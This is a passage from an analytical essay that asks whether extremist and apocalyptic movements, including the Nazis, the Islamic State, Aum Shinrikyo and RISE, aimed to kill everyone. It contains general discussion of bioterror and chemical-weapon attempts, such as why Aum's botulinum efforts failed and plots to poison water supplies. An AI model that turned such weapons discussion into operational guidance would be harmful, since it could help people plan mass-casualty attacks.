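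The Nazis also killed disabled German patients because they believed these patients weakened the German race. They wanted to preserve an ideal people, so even Germans could lose the regime's protection if they did not match the ideal.

### Killing as the rescue of humanity

Hitler also claimed to be saving people outside Germany. In *Mein Kampf* (1925), he warned that if the Jews triumphed over the other peoples of the world, the planet would again move through space without human beings. He concluded that by resisting them he was doing God's work. He imagined that the Jews threatened omnicide and that killing them would prevent it.

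In *Nazi Germany and the Jews* (1997), the historian Saul Friedländer calls this kind of belief redemptive antisemitism. He distinguishes it from ordinary racial antisemitism, in which hostility to Jews is one part of a wider theory of race, because it puts the struggle against the Jews at the centre of everything. Friedländer argues that it combined a fear of racial degeneration with a religious hope of salvation, which would come once the Jews were expelled or perhaps annihilated. He traces it to the circle around the composer Richard Wagner's family at Bayreuth.

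This kind of redemption requires survivors. Unlike the cathartic utopians, who condemn the whole world, Hitler blamed its corruption on the Jews and expected everyone else to recover once they were gone. He still did not care about most people, since he thought that only "Aryans" created civilisation and was prepared to starve tens of millions of Slavs.

The belief is also dangerous because someone convinced that defeat would leave the planet empty of people has a reason to take almost any risk to avoid it, including the risk of killing everyone. Hitler never had a weapon capable of that, and we can't know how he would have used one.

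### The order of March 1945

The strongest evidence against a simple division between those the Nazis planned to kill and those they meant to live comes from the last weeks of the war. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies inside Germany that the enemy could use. The population needed many of these things to survive. He justified the order on military grounds, arguing that the enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth when it retreated, so Germany should not hold back.

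Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave a darker explanation. He wrote that Hitler told him there was no need to worry about what the German people would need to survive, because they had proved to be the weaker nation, the future belonged to the stronger people of the East, and the best Germans were already dead.

Speer had strong reasons to make Hitler sound worse and himself better. At Nuremberg he presented himself as the man who had defied the order, and he received a 20-year sentence while other ministers were hanged. For decades he denied having known about the murder of the Jews. But in a private letter from 1971, made public in 2007, he admitted he was present in October 1943 when Himmler spoke openly of killing all the Jews.

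In this case there are reasons to believe at least the substance of what Speer wrote. He recorded Hitler's words in a letter to Hitler dated 29 March 1945, ten days after the order and well before any trial, although he may never have delivered it. Evidence that does not come from Speer also shows Hitler saying something very similar earlier. In November 1941 he told the Danish and Croatian foreign ministers that if the Germans were no longer strong enough to fight for their existence, they deserved to perish, and he would shed no tears for them.

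The remark fits the reasoning behind the murder of disabled patients. If a people earns its right to live by being strong, a defeated nation has lost that right, even one's own. Hitler's loyalty to living Germans was therefore conditional, which seriously weakens the argument that a movement will always protect its own side. A leader who thinks this way could do enormous harm to his followers once he is losing.

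Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and stores, but this is different from wanting all Germans dead, and he had no plan to kill them. According to Speer, he expected a stronger nation to inherit the future, so he did not expect humanity to end with Germany, despite the prophecy in *Mein Kampf*. Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies lacked, and Hitler never ordered its use. This is weaker evidence, because he may have feared retaliation or lacked the means to deliver it.

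Many of the army officers, local officials and factory managers who had to carry out the order delayed or ignored it, though Speer later claimed more of the credit than he deserved. Many of the institutions they served had cooperated in killing millions of foreigners, but these people refused to destroy what their own families needed, much as the argument about beneficiaries predicts.

Hitler's last instructions also assumed that his people would survive. In the political testament he dictated on 29 April 1945, the day before he killed himself, he urged his followers to keep the racial laws and described building a National Socialist state as the work of centuries to come. He may have written partly for effect, but neither statement makes sense from someone who wanted no humans left. The Nazi case therefore supports the claim that movements defined by an enemy do not seek to kill everyone,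 but it also shows that they can plan to kill tens of millions for the sake of the people they want to live.

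## The Spanish Inquisition and the Islamic State: the terms on which others could live

The Nazis chose their victims mostly by ancestry, but the Spanish Inquisition and the Islamic State judged people by religion. People can change their religion, or pretend to, so both groups could offer some of their victims a way to live. Those offers, and what happened to the people who accepted them, are good evidence of how many people each group wanted to kill.

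### A court for baptised Christians

The Spanish Inquisition was a court, not a movement. Ferdinand and Isabella founded it in 1478 to maintain Catholic orthodoxy, and according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Spanish Inquisition*, it remained under the monarchy's direct control until the monarchy abolished it in 1834. Its judges were mostly trained lawyers, many with experience in other courts. They recruited no fighters and had no plans for people outside the Spanish crown's lands.

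The Spanish Inquisition had authority only over baptised Christians, so Jews who had never converted were almost entirely beyond its reach. Jews nevertheless had the most reason to hate it, as a writer in The New York Review of Books points out. Many Jewish families had converted, often under threat of violence, and inquisitors suspected these converts, or conversos, of practising Judaism in secret. Conversos made up more than 95 per cent of the people the Inquisition punished in its first 20 years.

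The inquisitors were looking for heresy, which they defined as a baptised person's deliberate choice of a false belief. Dedieu and Knutsen (2023), in *The Trial of Faith in the Spanish Inquisition*, compared the inquisitors' manuals with trial records and found that in each trial the inquisitors wanted to prove and punish an offence, as other judges did, but also wanted the accused to repent and return to the Church. Heresy is a state of mind, so only a confession could really establish it, and the inquisitors took tears as a sign that a confession was sincere. People who convinced them of their repentance could rejoin the Church after a penance, sometimes even after a death sentence. Those who refused to repent, or who had repented once and relapsed, went to the secular authorities, who burned them under criminal law, so the inquisitors could claim that they killed nobody.

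Inquisitors also excused people who could not choose a belief. In 1613 the tribunal at Llerena decided that a widow named María Luisa was insane, suspended her trial and told her she could go where she wanted.

Inquisitors were often brutal in seeking repentance. They kept prisoners in solitary confinement for as long as they liked, and tortured some suspects partly for being French or Portuguese. A confession made to avoid being burned is poor evidence of repentance. But Dedieu and Knutsen conclude that the inquisitors' concern for souls was more than hypocrisy, and the many cases that ended in a reprimand, a small fine or an acquittal support their view.

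Henry Kamen's first book on the Inquisition, published in 1965, described it as a weapon for obliterating the conversos as a class that competed with older Christian families, according to a reviewer for the History Cooperative. Kamen had moved away from this view by 1985. Even if his earlier view was right, obliterating a class in this sense meant ending its separate place in society, which did not require killing all its members.

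### How many people the Inquisition executed

The upheavals of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries destroyed many of the full trial transcripts. Historians who want statistics therefore rely on the short case summaries that local tribunals sent to Madrid, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Introduction to inquisition trial transcripts and records*.

Jaime Contreras and Gustav Henningsen counted 44,674 trials in the surviving summaries from 1540 to 1700. The authorities executed 826 of the defendants, about 1.8 per cent, and burned effigies of another 778, who had fled or were already dead.

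Karlikowski, in *Spanish Inquisition*, warns that writers often mistake these figures for complete totals. Only about half of the annual reports survive, and none from Cuenca. Henningsen later estimated that the true number of trials was about 87,000. The summaries also begin too late to cover the deadliest decades. Kamen estimates no more than 3,000 executions in the Inquisition's whole history, about 2,000 of them in its first 40 years. Karlikowski thinks this is certainly too low, because the records of individual tribunals already confirm about 4,500.

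Karlikowski estimates that the Spanish Inquisition's 160,000 trials led to 7,300 executions, an average of about 21 a year over 340 years. About 12 per cent of trials before 1540 ended in execution, then 1.8 per cent until 1700 and less than 1 per cent after that. Another historian, Andrea Del Col, estimates 12,100 executions.

### The expulsions

The Crown ordered the mass expulsions that people often associate with the Inquisition. The *Edict of the Expulsion of the Jews*, which Ferdinand and Isabella issued in 1492, gave every Jew in their kingdoms until the end of July to leave, on pain of death and the loss of all property. In practice Jews had three months to choose between conversion and exile, according to the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *March 31, 1492 Expulsion of Jews From Spain*. Those who converted could stay, but the Inquisition could then put them on trial.

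Between 1609 and 1614 Philip III expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to convert. Nearly all of them were baptised, which had been the condition for staying in Spain, but officials still doubted their faith and loyalty. Some churchmen wanted harsher measures, and in 1587 the bishop of Segorbe had proposed shipping the Moriscos to Newfoundland and castrating them so that they would die out. The crown chose expulsion, mostly to North Africa. Relying on such terms is risky, because rulers can withdraw them from people who have already accepted, as the crown did with the Moriscos.

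The Inquisition is a poor comparison for a modern armed group. Its officials served a state that already ruled the people they judged. They questioned suspects one at a time, so a weapon that killed indiscriminately would have been useless to them. Their record shows that people can be certain of an absolute truth, and burn others for denying it, without wanting to kill everyone who rejects it. But it provides almost no evidence about a group that has no courts or subjects and doesn't care whether anyone repents.

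### How the Islamic State said the war could end

The Islamic State is a better test, because it was a violent movement that openly declared war on most of the world. But it also wanted to govern. The Institute for the Study of War describes the courts, aid distribution and law enforcement that the group ran in Iraq and Syria as steps towards a functioning caliphate, a state whose ruler claims authority over all Muslims. A state needs living subjects, so this goal fits what the argument from beneficiaries predicts.

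The group's clearest account of its aims is "Why We Hate You and Why We Fight You", an unsigned article in the July 2016 issue of its English-language magazine, Dabiq. *The Islamic State Explains Why It Hates The West* (Orton, 2016) reproduces it in full. The article lists six reasons for hating Westerners, in this order: their disbelief in Islam, their secular laws, their atheists, their insults to Islam, their killing of Muslims and their invasions of Muslim lands. The author calls foreign policy a secondary reason and says the hatred would continue even if the bombing stopped.

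The author treats hating unbelievers and fighting them as different things, so the hatred does not amount to a wish to kill them all. Only conversion would end the hatred, but the fighting could also end if Westerners paid jizya, a tax that historically allowed some non-Muslims to live under Muslim rule, and lived "in humiliation". The group could agree to a temporary truce if it needed to deal with more urgent threats. The author even claims to be fighting for the salvation of the people the group attacks.

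There are reasons to distrust this offer. Analysts at the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, write that this issue of Dabiq addressed the group's enemies more than earlier issues had, and link its message to serious battlefield setbacks. Such losses give a group a motive to seem rational. The Counter Extremism Project attributes the article to John Georgelas, an American member of the group, who presumably knew how to write for an American audience.

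But the article is hardly conciliatory. It says readers can delay the war but can end it only by submitting. The Islamic State took these conditions from medieval Islamic law and had already been applying them for two years to the people it conquered. Its treatment of those people is stronger evidence than anything it wrote for foreigners.

The group also published texts that offered no terms. A writer in its later magazine, Rumiyah (2017), vowed to exterminate an enemy or die trying, "with no third option". Even this vow was directed at God's enemies, not at humanity as a whole.

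### The Yazidis

Dabiq offered jizya only to "those afforded this option", which excluded the Yazidis, a religious minority centred on the Sinjar region of northern Iraq. Before the Islamic State attacked Sinjar on 3 August 2014, its leaders asked students of Islamic law how fighters should treat the Yazidis. According to the group's later account in Dabiq, the students considered whether Yazidis were originally pagans or were Muslims who had abandoned Islam. They decided that the Yazidis were originally pagans, so the Yazidis, unlike Jews and Christians, could not pay to keep their religion, and fighters could enslave the women. By the same legal reasoning, women who had abandoned Islam would have had to repent or die.

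*They came to destroy* (2016), by the UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria, describes what followed. It draws on interviews with 45 people, including survivors, religious leaders and smugglers, and found that fighters across the region had separated families in almost exactly the same way. They killed men, and boys of about 12 or older, who refused to convert. They took boys from the age of seven to training camps, and sold women and girls as young as nine into sexual slavery. The group let individual fighters buy about 80 per cent of the women and girls and kept the rest as collective property. At one site, fighters shot the women who were about 60 or older.

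Conversion gave Yazidis little protection. The Islamic State moved families who converted into villages that their Shia inhabitants had fled, put the men to forced labour, and executed people who repeatedly tried to escape. In the spring of 2015 its officials appear to have decided that the conversions were false. They emptied the villages and separated the families, and the commission found little information about what had happened to the men. Like the Moriscos, these families had accepted the only terms available and then lost what they had been promised.

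Fox News' *ISIS committing genocide against Yazidis, UN panel finds* reports a UN estimate of about 5,000 men killed. A later survey of displaced families, which Valeria Cetorelli and colleagues published in 2017, estimated that about 3,100 people died and about 6,800 were kidnapped. All of Sinjar's roughly 400,000 Yazidis had fled, died or been captured.

The commission concluded that the Islamic State had committed genocide and was still committing it. In law, genocide means certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. These acts include killing, inflicting serious harm, preventing births and transferring children to another group. People can therefore commit genocide without wanting every member of the group dead.

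The Islamic State wanted nobody in its territory to live as a Yazidi. Killing men, enslaving women and raising boys as Muslim fighters all served that purpose. So did separating the sexes, because Yazidi tradition requires a child to have two Yazidi parents and doesn't allow conversion to the faith. The Nazi plan for the Jews was different, because the Nazis still counted a Jew who converted as a Jew.

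The commission found that the group had not treated any other religious community under its control in a comparable way. Its fighters left Sinjar's Arab villagers in their homes, and Christians who paid jizya could in theory keep their religion.

### Takfir

A group that spares its own side can still kill most people if it keeps narrowing its definition of that side. Jihadist groups do this through takfir, the practice of declaring that someone who professes Islam is an unbeliever. Under the rules the Islamic State followed, a Christian could pay a tax and remain a Christian, but a person declared an apostate had to repent or die.

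The group applied this to Shia Muslims, of whom there are probably around 200 million. In a passage from Dabiq translated by MEMRI, which monitors Middle Eastern media, a writer celebrates an attack on Shia in Dhaka and calls the more than 100 dead and wounded "murtadeen", or apostates. The group also applied it to Sunni rivals. Dabiq's *They Plot and Allah Plots* (2015) accuses members of Faylaq al-Sham, a Syrian Islamist faction that fought alongside al-Qaeda's local branch, of apostasy.

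| People | Terms the group recognised | Examples of what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Sunni Muslims | Obedience to its law | Governed several million people, and massacred hundreds from the Sheitat tribe, which rebelled in 2014 |
| Christians | Conversion, jizya or war | Drove almost all Christians out of Mosul in 2014, and beheaded 21 in Libya in 2015 |
| Yazidis | Conversion or death for men, slavery for women | Killed thousands and enslaved thousands more |
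| Shia and other Muslims it called apostates | Repentance or death | Killed up to 1,700 mostly Shia recruits near Tikrit in June 2014 |

The group's propagandists also tried to make neutrality impossible. The Intercept (2015) quotes a passage in Dabiq that presents the January 2015 attacks in Paris, on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a kosher supermarket, as a way to "destroy the grayzone everywhere". The term referred to Muslims who lived peacefully among non-Muslims. The propagandists hoped a backlash would force these Muslims to choose a side.

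Takfir, the practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, could in principle go on until hardly anyone was left. A faction inside the Islamic State, known as the Hazimis after the Saudi preacher Ahmad al-Hazimi, argued that anyone who excused an unbeliever on grounds of ignorance was an unbeliever too. By that logic, a Muslim who failed to condemn the excuser was also an unbeliever, and so on without end. The Islamic State's leaders imprisoned and executed some of the Hazimis, partly because the doctrine threatened their own standing as Muslims. Leaders who want to rule have a strong reason to stop takfir before it reaches their own followers and most of their subjects. A tiny sect with no territory has less reason to stop it.

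### The last battle

The Islamic State named its magazine *Dabiq* after a small town in northern Syria. The first issue quotes a saying attributed to Muhammad that the Day of Judgement will not come until the "Romans", whom the group took to be the Christian West, land at Dabiq or nearby al-Amaq. An army from Medina will fight them, and a third of it will flee. In the traditional text, another third dies, and the last third wins and goes on to conquer Constantinople. In the magazine's version, Jesus descends to lead the Muslims against Satan, according to *Islamic State and the Others* by Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a Syrian activist group that documented life under the Islamic State.

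The number of survivors depends on the version. Graeme Wood's 2015 Atlantic article *What ISIS Really Wants* describes one that a supporter of the group in Australia told him. After the victory at Dabiq, an anti-Messiah kills so many of the caliphate's fighters that only 5,000 remain, trapped in Jerusalem, until Jesus returns and saves them. In another traditional saying, God eventually sends a gentle wind that takes the soul of every believer, and the world ends with only the wicked left alive. Everyone dies in that story, but no human kills them, and the believers expect paradise.

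The group did try to hasten the battle. In November 2014 it released a video from Dabiq in which a masked man stood over the severed head of Peter Kassig, an American aid worker, and said that his comrades were eagerly waiting for the rest of the American army. That is closer to provoking the apocalypse than waiting for it, although the group wanted to provoke a ground war that it expected some of its own side to survive.

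In *The ISIS Apocalypse* (2015), William McCants argues that the Islamic State had already become less convinced that the end of the world was near. Abu Hamza al-Muhajir, who helped lead its predecessor until his death in 2010, rushed to found a state for the Mahdi, the saviour expected at the end of time, because he was sure the Mahdi would soon appear. His successors still used prophecy to attract recruits but put more effort into building the caliphate.

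The Islamic State's response to losing Dabiq supports McCants. In September 2016, as Turkish-backed Syrian rebels approached the town, the group launched Rumiyah, a magazine named after Rome. Each issue carried al-Muhajir's vow that the group's fighters would rest only beneath that city's olive trees. Shortly before the rebels took Dabiq in October, the group's propagandists described the fighting as a "lesser" battle that would lead to the great one. Most of its fighters then withdrew instead of dying for the prophecy. The leaders had wanted to force the end of the world, but they postponed it even though they had the prophesied place and something like the prophesied enemy.

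### Why both sides can cite the Islamic State

Some people cite the Islamic State's prophecies as evidence that it wanted everyone dead, while others cite its plans for ruling as evidence that it did not. Torres argued for both views in 2016, first that it did and later that it did not. The later view fits the evidence better, because the group wanted a living community of believers, offered many of its enemies ways to survive, and suppressed members whose doctrine would have condemned nearly everyone.

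Its aims were still extreme. According to the Pew Research Center, about 3 billion people in 2010 had no religion or were Hindus, Buddhists or followers of folk religions. If the Islamic State had treated all of them as it treated the Yazidis, none could have paid to keep their beliefs. Many would presumably have converted to save their lives. The number of deaths is impossible to estimate but could have been enormous.

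The Islamic State's terms also assumed that it would conquer one town at a time and could offer them to the people there. In 2014 the journalists Harald Doornbos and Jenan Moussa reported in Foreign Policy on a laptop that had belonged to a Tunisian member. It held notes on spreading plague and al-Fahd's ruling on weapons of mass destruction, which allowed Muslims to use them if they could not win in any other way, even if this wiped the unbelievers and their descendants off the earth. One man's files do not establish the group's policy, but they show that a member could find religious permission for annihilation alongside the official terms.

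A plague would give nobody the chance to convert or pay, and it would kill Muslims too. The wish to keep believers alive would restrain someone who expected the disease to spread everywhere, but less so if he believed 5,000 survivors were enough for victory.

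## Groups that tried to bring about the end of the world

The Islamic State's leaders put prophecy aside when it interfered with governing. Other groups, which had no territory to lose, organised their lives around the end of the world. An apocalyptic group believes the present world is about to end. A passive one waits for the end, and an active one tries to bring it about.

Kallenborn and Ackerman count many of these groups among the cathartic utopians, who want to replace a corrupt world with a better one. They find such groups at the extremes of Christianity and of Sunni and Shia Islam, in new religious movements, and among people who expect extraterrestrials to save them. Their examples are Aum Shinrikyo, which killed strangers on trains; the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, a Christian survivalist group in Arkansas that stored poison but never used it; and Heaven's Gate,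 whose members killed only themselves.

Expecting the end of the world is too common to mark a group as dangerous. In Pew Research Center surveys cited by Torres, 41 per cent of Americans said in 2010 that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and 83 per cent of people in Afghanistan said in 2012 that the Mahdi would return in their lifetime. Almost all of them wait peacefully. According to the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, whom Torres also cites, people tend to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens an identity they cannot bear to lose and no ordinary remedy seems to exist. That may explain why people come to expect the end, but not why a few of them decide to cause it. Aum left enough sermons, testimony and court records for historians to trace how it moved from expecting the end to trying to cause it.

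### Asahara's prophecies

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher whose original name was Chizuo Matsumoto, started a small group in Tokyo in 1984 and renamed it Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. He mixed Buddhist and Hindu ideas with Christian ones, including Armageddon. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and probably more in Russia. Over 1,000 of them had given it their property and lived in its communes as monks and nuns.

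In the late 1980s Asahara taught that a nuclear war was coming, but that Aum could avert it by training 30,000 people to reach enlightenment. When too few people joined, he said that Aum could still limit the deaths to a quarter of the world's population, and later that even this was becoming impossible. One prediction, which US Senate investigators quoted in 1995, was that an American-led alliance would attack Japan between 1996 and early 1998 and that nine out of ten people in its large cities would die.

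Every version of Asahara's prophecy had survivors. In one version that Torres quotes, the survivors would be people "with great karma" and people under Aum's protection, so they might include some outsiders. The prophecies grew darker as recruitment fell short, which suggests that Asahara was partly explaining his own disappointments.

### Killing as rescue

Aum's first victims were its own members. In September 1988 a man died during a harsh ascetic exercise, and the leaders secretly burned his body because a scandal might have cost Aum its legal recognition as a religion. Five months later they killed a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. In November 1989 disciples murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

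Asahara already had a doctrine that justified this. In Tibetan Buddhism, phowa is a practice that guides a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth. Asahara, who called it poa, taught that an enlightened teacher could do the same by ordering a killing. He claimed that people who went on living in a corrupt world would accumulate bad karma and fall into hell, so killing them at the right moment saved them. He had mentioned the idea in a sermon in January 1987, before anyone in the group had killed, so he did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

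Poa, Asahara's doctrine that killing people could rescue them from bad karma, is in one respect more dangerous than hatred. Mass killers usually claim that their victims are a threat, but poa could justify killing people who threatened nobody. It applied to almost anyone outside Aum, because Asahara believed they were all accumulating bad karma. It also undermines the argument that a movement needs living beneficiaries, since he counted the dead as beneficiaries. His loyal followers had less need of this rescue, because their training was supposed to save them while they were alive.

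### From murder to mass murder

In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. All of them lost, and Asahara received only 1,783 votes. Aum's members had already murdered four people by then, although Kallenborn and Ackerman write that the group turned to violence after this failure. Following the defeat, Asahara began to consider killing on a larger scale.

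Disciples of Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, later testified that he told about 20 of them that ordinary teaching could no longer save people. He said he would spread botulinum, a bacterial poison, across the whole world to "poa" its inhabitants, meaning to kill them so that their souls would supposedly be reborn in a higher realm. In April 1990, Aum held a retreat for its followers on Ishigaki, an island in the far south-west of Japan. Meanwhile, a few members tried to spray the poison around Tokyo, but nobody fell ill.

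Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, counts at least ten attempts by Aum to release biological agents, none of which worked. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that investigated why they failed and interviewed key members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). One reason, Danzig said at the launch of the study's first edition, is that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum had young scientists with good degrees, but very few of them had that kind of experience.

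The group's structure also hindered its weapons work. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on accounts by insiders. Nobody could contradict the guru, so he could start expensive projects at once, but he could also misdirect them, and his subordinates had little reason to tell him when something had failed. The chemical programme did better, although leaks injured its workers. Aum built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin, and although the plant never came close to that amount, a small laboratory produced enough to kill people.

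These failures are only partly reassuring. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that they did not dissuade Aum, which kept trying for about five years. It could continue because nobody stopped it. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, argues that people who deny the danger of bioterrorism develop tunnel vision, and that this is why US intelligence officials missed Aum entirely, although it was openly hostile to the United States.

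### The attacks of 1994 and 1995

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute against the group. The judges survived, but seven other people died. An eighth victim, a woman who never recovered, died in 2008. The police first suspected her husband, who had reported the attack. That winter, Aum members used another nerve agent, VX, to attack people Asahara regarded as enemies, killing one man.

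On 1 January 1995 a Japanese newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near Aum's compound. Aum hurriedly destroyed most of its stock. At the end of February its members kidnapped the brother of a woman who had left the group, and he died in captivity. The police then prepared to raid Aum's buildings. According to Yoshihiro Inoue, a senior disciple, Asahara and his closest aides talked in his car on 18 March about the coming raid, and one of them suggested releasing sarin on the subway.

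Two days later, five members released sarin on five trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station that serves Japan's main ministries and the police headquarters. They injured several thousand people. The police raided the compound on 22 March anyway and arrested Asahara in May. Japan executed him and 12 of his followers in 2018.

Sources give different death tolls for the subway attack because some victims died, or entered the official count, much later than others. Torres gives 12, the number in Asahara's murder conviction. Kallenborn and Ackerman give 13, which includes a victim added in later counts. Sachiko Asakawa, whom the sarin had left severely disabled, became the fourteenth when she died in March 2020. Aum's chemical attacks killed 23 people in total, including those who died in the Matsumoto attack and the VX murder.

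### What Aum wanted

The subway attack is poor evidence that Aum wanted everyone dead. Its planners chose the date and target because of the police raid, and most of the passengers survived. Of the motives Tucker lists for Aum's attacks as a whole, only fulfilling a prophecy concerns the end of the world. The others are removing enemies and rivals, stopping an adverse court ruling, and seizing control of the Japanese government.

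The evidence that Aum wanted a world war is better, but writers often misidentify the war. Kallenborn and Ackerman's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, says that Aum wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991, so that cannot have been the aim of the later attacks. By the time of those attacks, Asahara was predicting an American attack on Japan.

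In June 1994 Aum reorganised itself as a shadow government, with its own ministries and Asahara at its head, and members drafted a constitution for the state they hoped to found. It had bought a military helicopter in Russia. The Tokyo court that sentenced Asahara to death in 2004 concluded that he had wanted to rule Japan and had used salvation as a pretext. This plan would have killed a great many people in Tokyo but left survivors for him to rule.

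The best evidence of a wish to kill nearly everyone is what Asahara reportedly said after the election. It deserves some caution, because the disciples who reported it were on trial for serious crimes and had reason to blame him. He never gave a coherent account himself, and in court he blamed the disciples. But the remark fits the doctrine he had been preaching for three years, and Aum did try to carry out a small part of the plan. The retreat on Ishigaki suggests that he meant his followers to survive, which would mean that even on this evidence he wanted to kill nearly everyone, not everyone. Botulinum poisoning was also unsuitable for this aim because it does not spread from person to person.

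Scholars disagree about how much the prophecy explains. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), argues that Aum was the first group to combine extreme religious fanaticism with weapons of mass destruction in a project to end the world. In his account, Asahara tried to bring about Armageddon because he could not bear to wait for it, the weapons strengthened his sense of limitless power, and his followers came to see murder as altruism.

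Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, argues in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000) that Aum Shinrikyo's violence began inside the group, with brutal training and a death that the leaders covered up. Each crime gave them more to hide, and each setback convinced them that the outside world was persecuting them. He sees the 1995 Tokyo subway attack as an improvised act by people who were about to be caught.

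Reader's account explains the subway attack better because it accounts for the date. But fear of the police does not explain the sarin plant. A group that only wanted to hide its crimes would have had no use for 70 tonnes of nerve agent, and building the plant attracted the attention it feared. Lifton is more convincing about why Aum had such weapons, though he overstates how consistently the group pursued the end of the world.

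Both accounts concern a few dozen people. Most members knew nothing about the weapons, and many refused to believe the news after the attack. Aum shows that a group's members need not all share its leader's aim. Aum's members gave Asahara money, labour and scientific training because they wanted enlightenment, and he used all three to make weapons.

### RISE and its sixteen survivors

RISE had the clearest plan of any group here to kill nearly everyone. Allen Schwander, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, founded it in November 1971 while they were students at Chicago City College. According to a case study quoted in Koerner (2013), *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, Schwander argued in his six-page manifesto that humanity was destroying itself and the planet, and that only the near-extermination of humanity could save the environment. He wanted 16 survivors, in eight couples. One informant remembered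 that the E in the group's name stood for "Extermination".

Other sources describe the plotters as racists. When they were arrested, the state's attorney, Edward Hanrahan, said that they had formed a white racist organisation whose members would found a "master race". *Attempt to poison Chicago's waters*, from World's Water, attributes the plot to a right-wing "Order of the Rising Sun". The manifesto is better evidence of the group's purpose than a prosecutor's public statement. The disagreement also matters little for how many people they wanted to kill, since Hanrahan too said that the members would be immune and would survive to start a new population.

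According to Tucker, the founders first wanted to kill everyone in the world, but soon narrowed the plan to the people of five states around Chicago. By January 1972 they were preparing to contaminate Chicago's water supply with typhoid. Pera had used a college laboratory and had volunteered at a hospital, where staff made him leave after discovering that he was growing his own bacteria. Tests confirmed that the two men had typhoid cultures. But experts cited in World's Water thought the attack would probably have harmed nobody, because the city chlorinated its water.

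Even without chlorine, the attack would have killed only a tiny fraction of the people Schwander wanted dead. He and Pera scaled down their method to what they could manage, but there is no sign that they gave up the larger aim. Viewed on its own, the Chicago plot would have looked like an attack on a city.

Two recruits ended the plot by going to the police. Carus reports that RISE had seven or eight members, and that these two had already received two injections against typhoid and were due a third. They had been promised a place among the survivors, but were apparently alarmed by what the founders were planning. They went to the police on 16 January, about two months after the group began, and officers arrested Schwander and Pera two days later.

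The group requirement would lead us to expect this. RISE's aim also made it vulnerable, because Schwander could not repopulate the earth alone and had to tell other people his plan. Someone who wanted no survivors would not need to recruit for that purpose, and would have fewer confidants who might go to the police.

Both men skipped bail and reached Cuba, where the authorities later imprisoned Schwander for "counterrevolutionary activities". Carus could not establish what happened to him after that. Pera returned to the United States in late 1974, made a plea agreement, and received only five years' probation.

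If RISE had somehow succeeded in killing everyone but its 16 survivors, it might still have caused human extinction by mistake. One accident or epidemic could have killed all 16, and even if they had lived, their descendants would have needed to have children with close relatives for generations.

### The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord

The preacher James Ellison settled his followers on a remote property in northern Arkansas in the 1970s. They expected American society to collapse and at first stored food so they could take in refugees. They then adopted Christian Identity, a doctrine that treats white Europeans as the true Israelites and Jews as children of Satan. By 1983 members were committing robbery, arson and bombings. Like Aum, the group began by preparing for a catastrophe and later tried to hasten one.

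FBI agents surrounded the property in April 1985, and after a few days Ellison surrendered without a fight. The agents found a drum of cyanide among the weapons. It held far too little poison to harm a city, but Kerry Noble, Ellison's deputy, later explained that the group had intended to poison the water supplies of large cities because they believed that punishing sinners would hasten the Messiah's return. They did not worry about killing the wrong people, because they trusted God to ensure that only the guilty died.

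They were active believers, but they do not appear to have wanted to kill nearly everyone themselves. Their enemies were chiefly Jews, Black people and the federal government, and they meant to bring a white Christian community through the disaster. They were dangerous because they trusted God to choose the victims, and people who believe that see no need to restrict a weapon to their enemies.

### Heaven's Gate and Jonestown

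Marshall Applewhite, the leader of Heaven's Gate, taught that the earth was about to be "recycled" and that people could escape only by leaving their bodies behind, so he expected everyone who stayed to die. But the group did nothing to bring that about. Its members believed that higher beings would do the recycling, and killing anyone else would not have helped them board the spacecraft they expected to escape on. The members who died by suicide were all adults, and many recorded cheerful farewell messages.

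The deaths at Jonestown were closer to mass murder. Jim Jones, the founder of an American church called the Peoples Temple, moved his congregation to northern California in the 1960s, partly because he expected a nuclear war and thought the area would be safer. Most of his followers later moved with him to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from the settlement killed the US congressman Leo Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Jones then told his followers that soldiers would come for them and their children, and that they should die first.

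More than 900 people died that day, about 300 of them children. Adults gave the children poison before taking it themselves, while armed guards stood by. In a recording, one woman, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down. Some adults probably died willingly, but the children could not consent, so "mass suicide" is misleading. Torres describes a similar case in Uganda, where the leaders of the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God killed 778 people in 2000, after a prophecy failed and members became restless.

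Jones and Applewhite destroyed their own side, which a movement will not do according to the argument from beneficiaries. Like Asahara, Jones presented death as a rescue from something worse, but he offered it to his own followers rather than to strangers. Neither Jones nor Applewhite planned to kill the rest of humanity.

### None for omnicide, one or two for near-total killing

| Group | Who would live | What it did | Aim |
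|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Its followers, and perhaps some others | Killed 23 people in chemical attacks, and others by other means | Near-total killing in 1990, if the testimony is right; later, power over Japan |
| RISE | Eight couples | Grew typhoid bacteria | Near-total killing |
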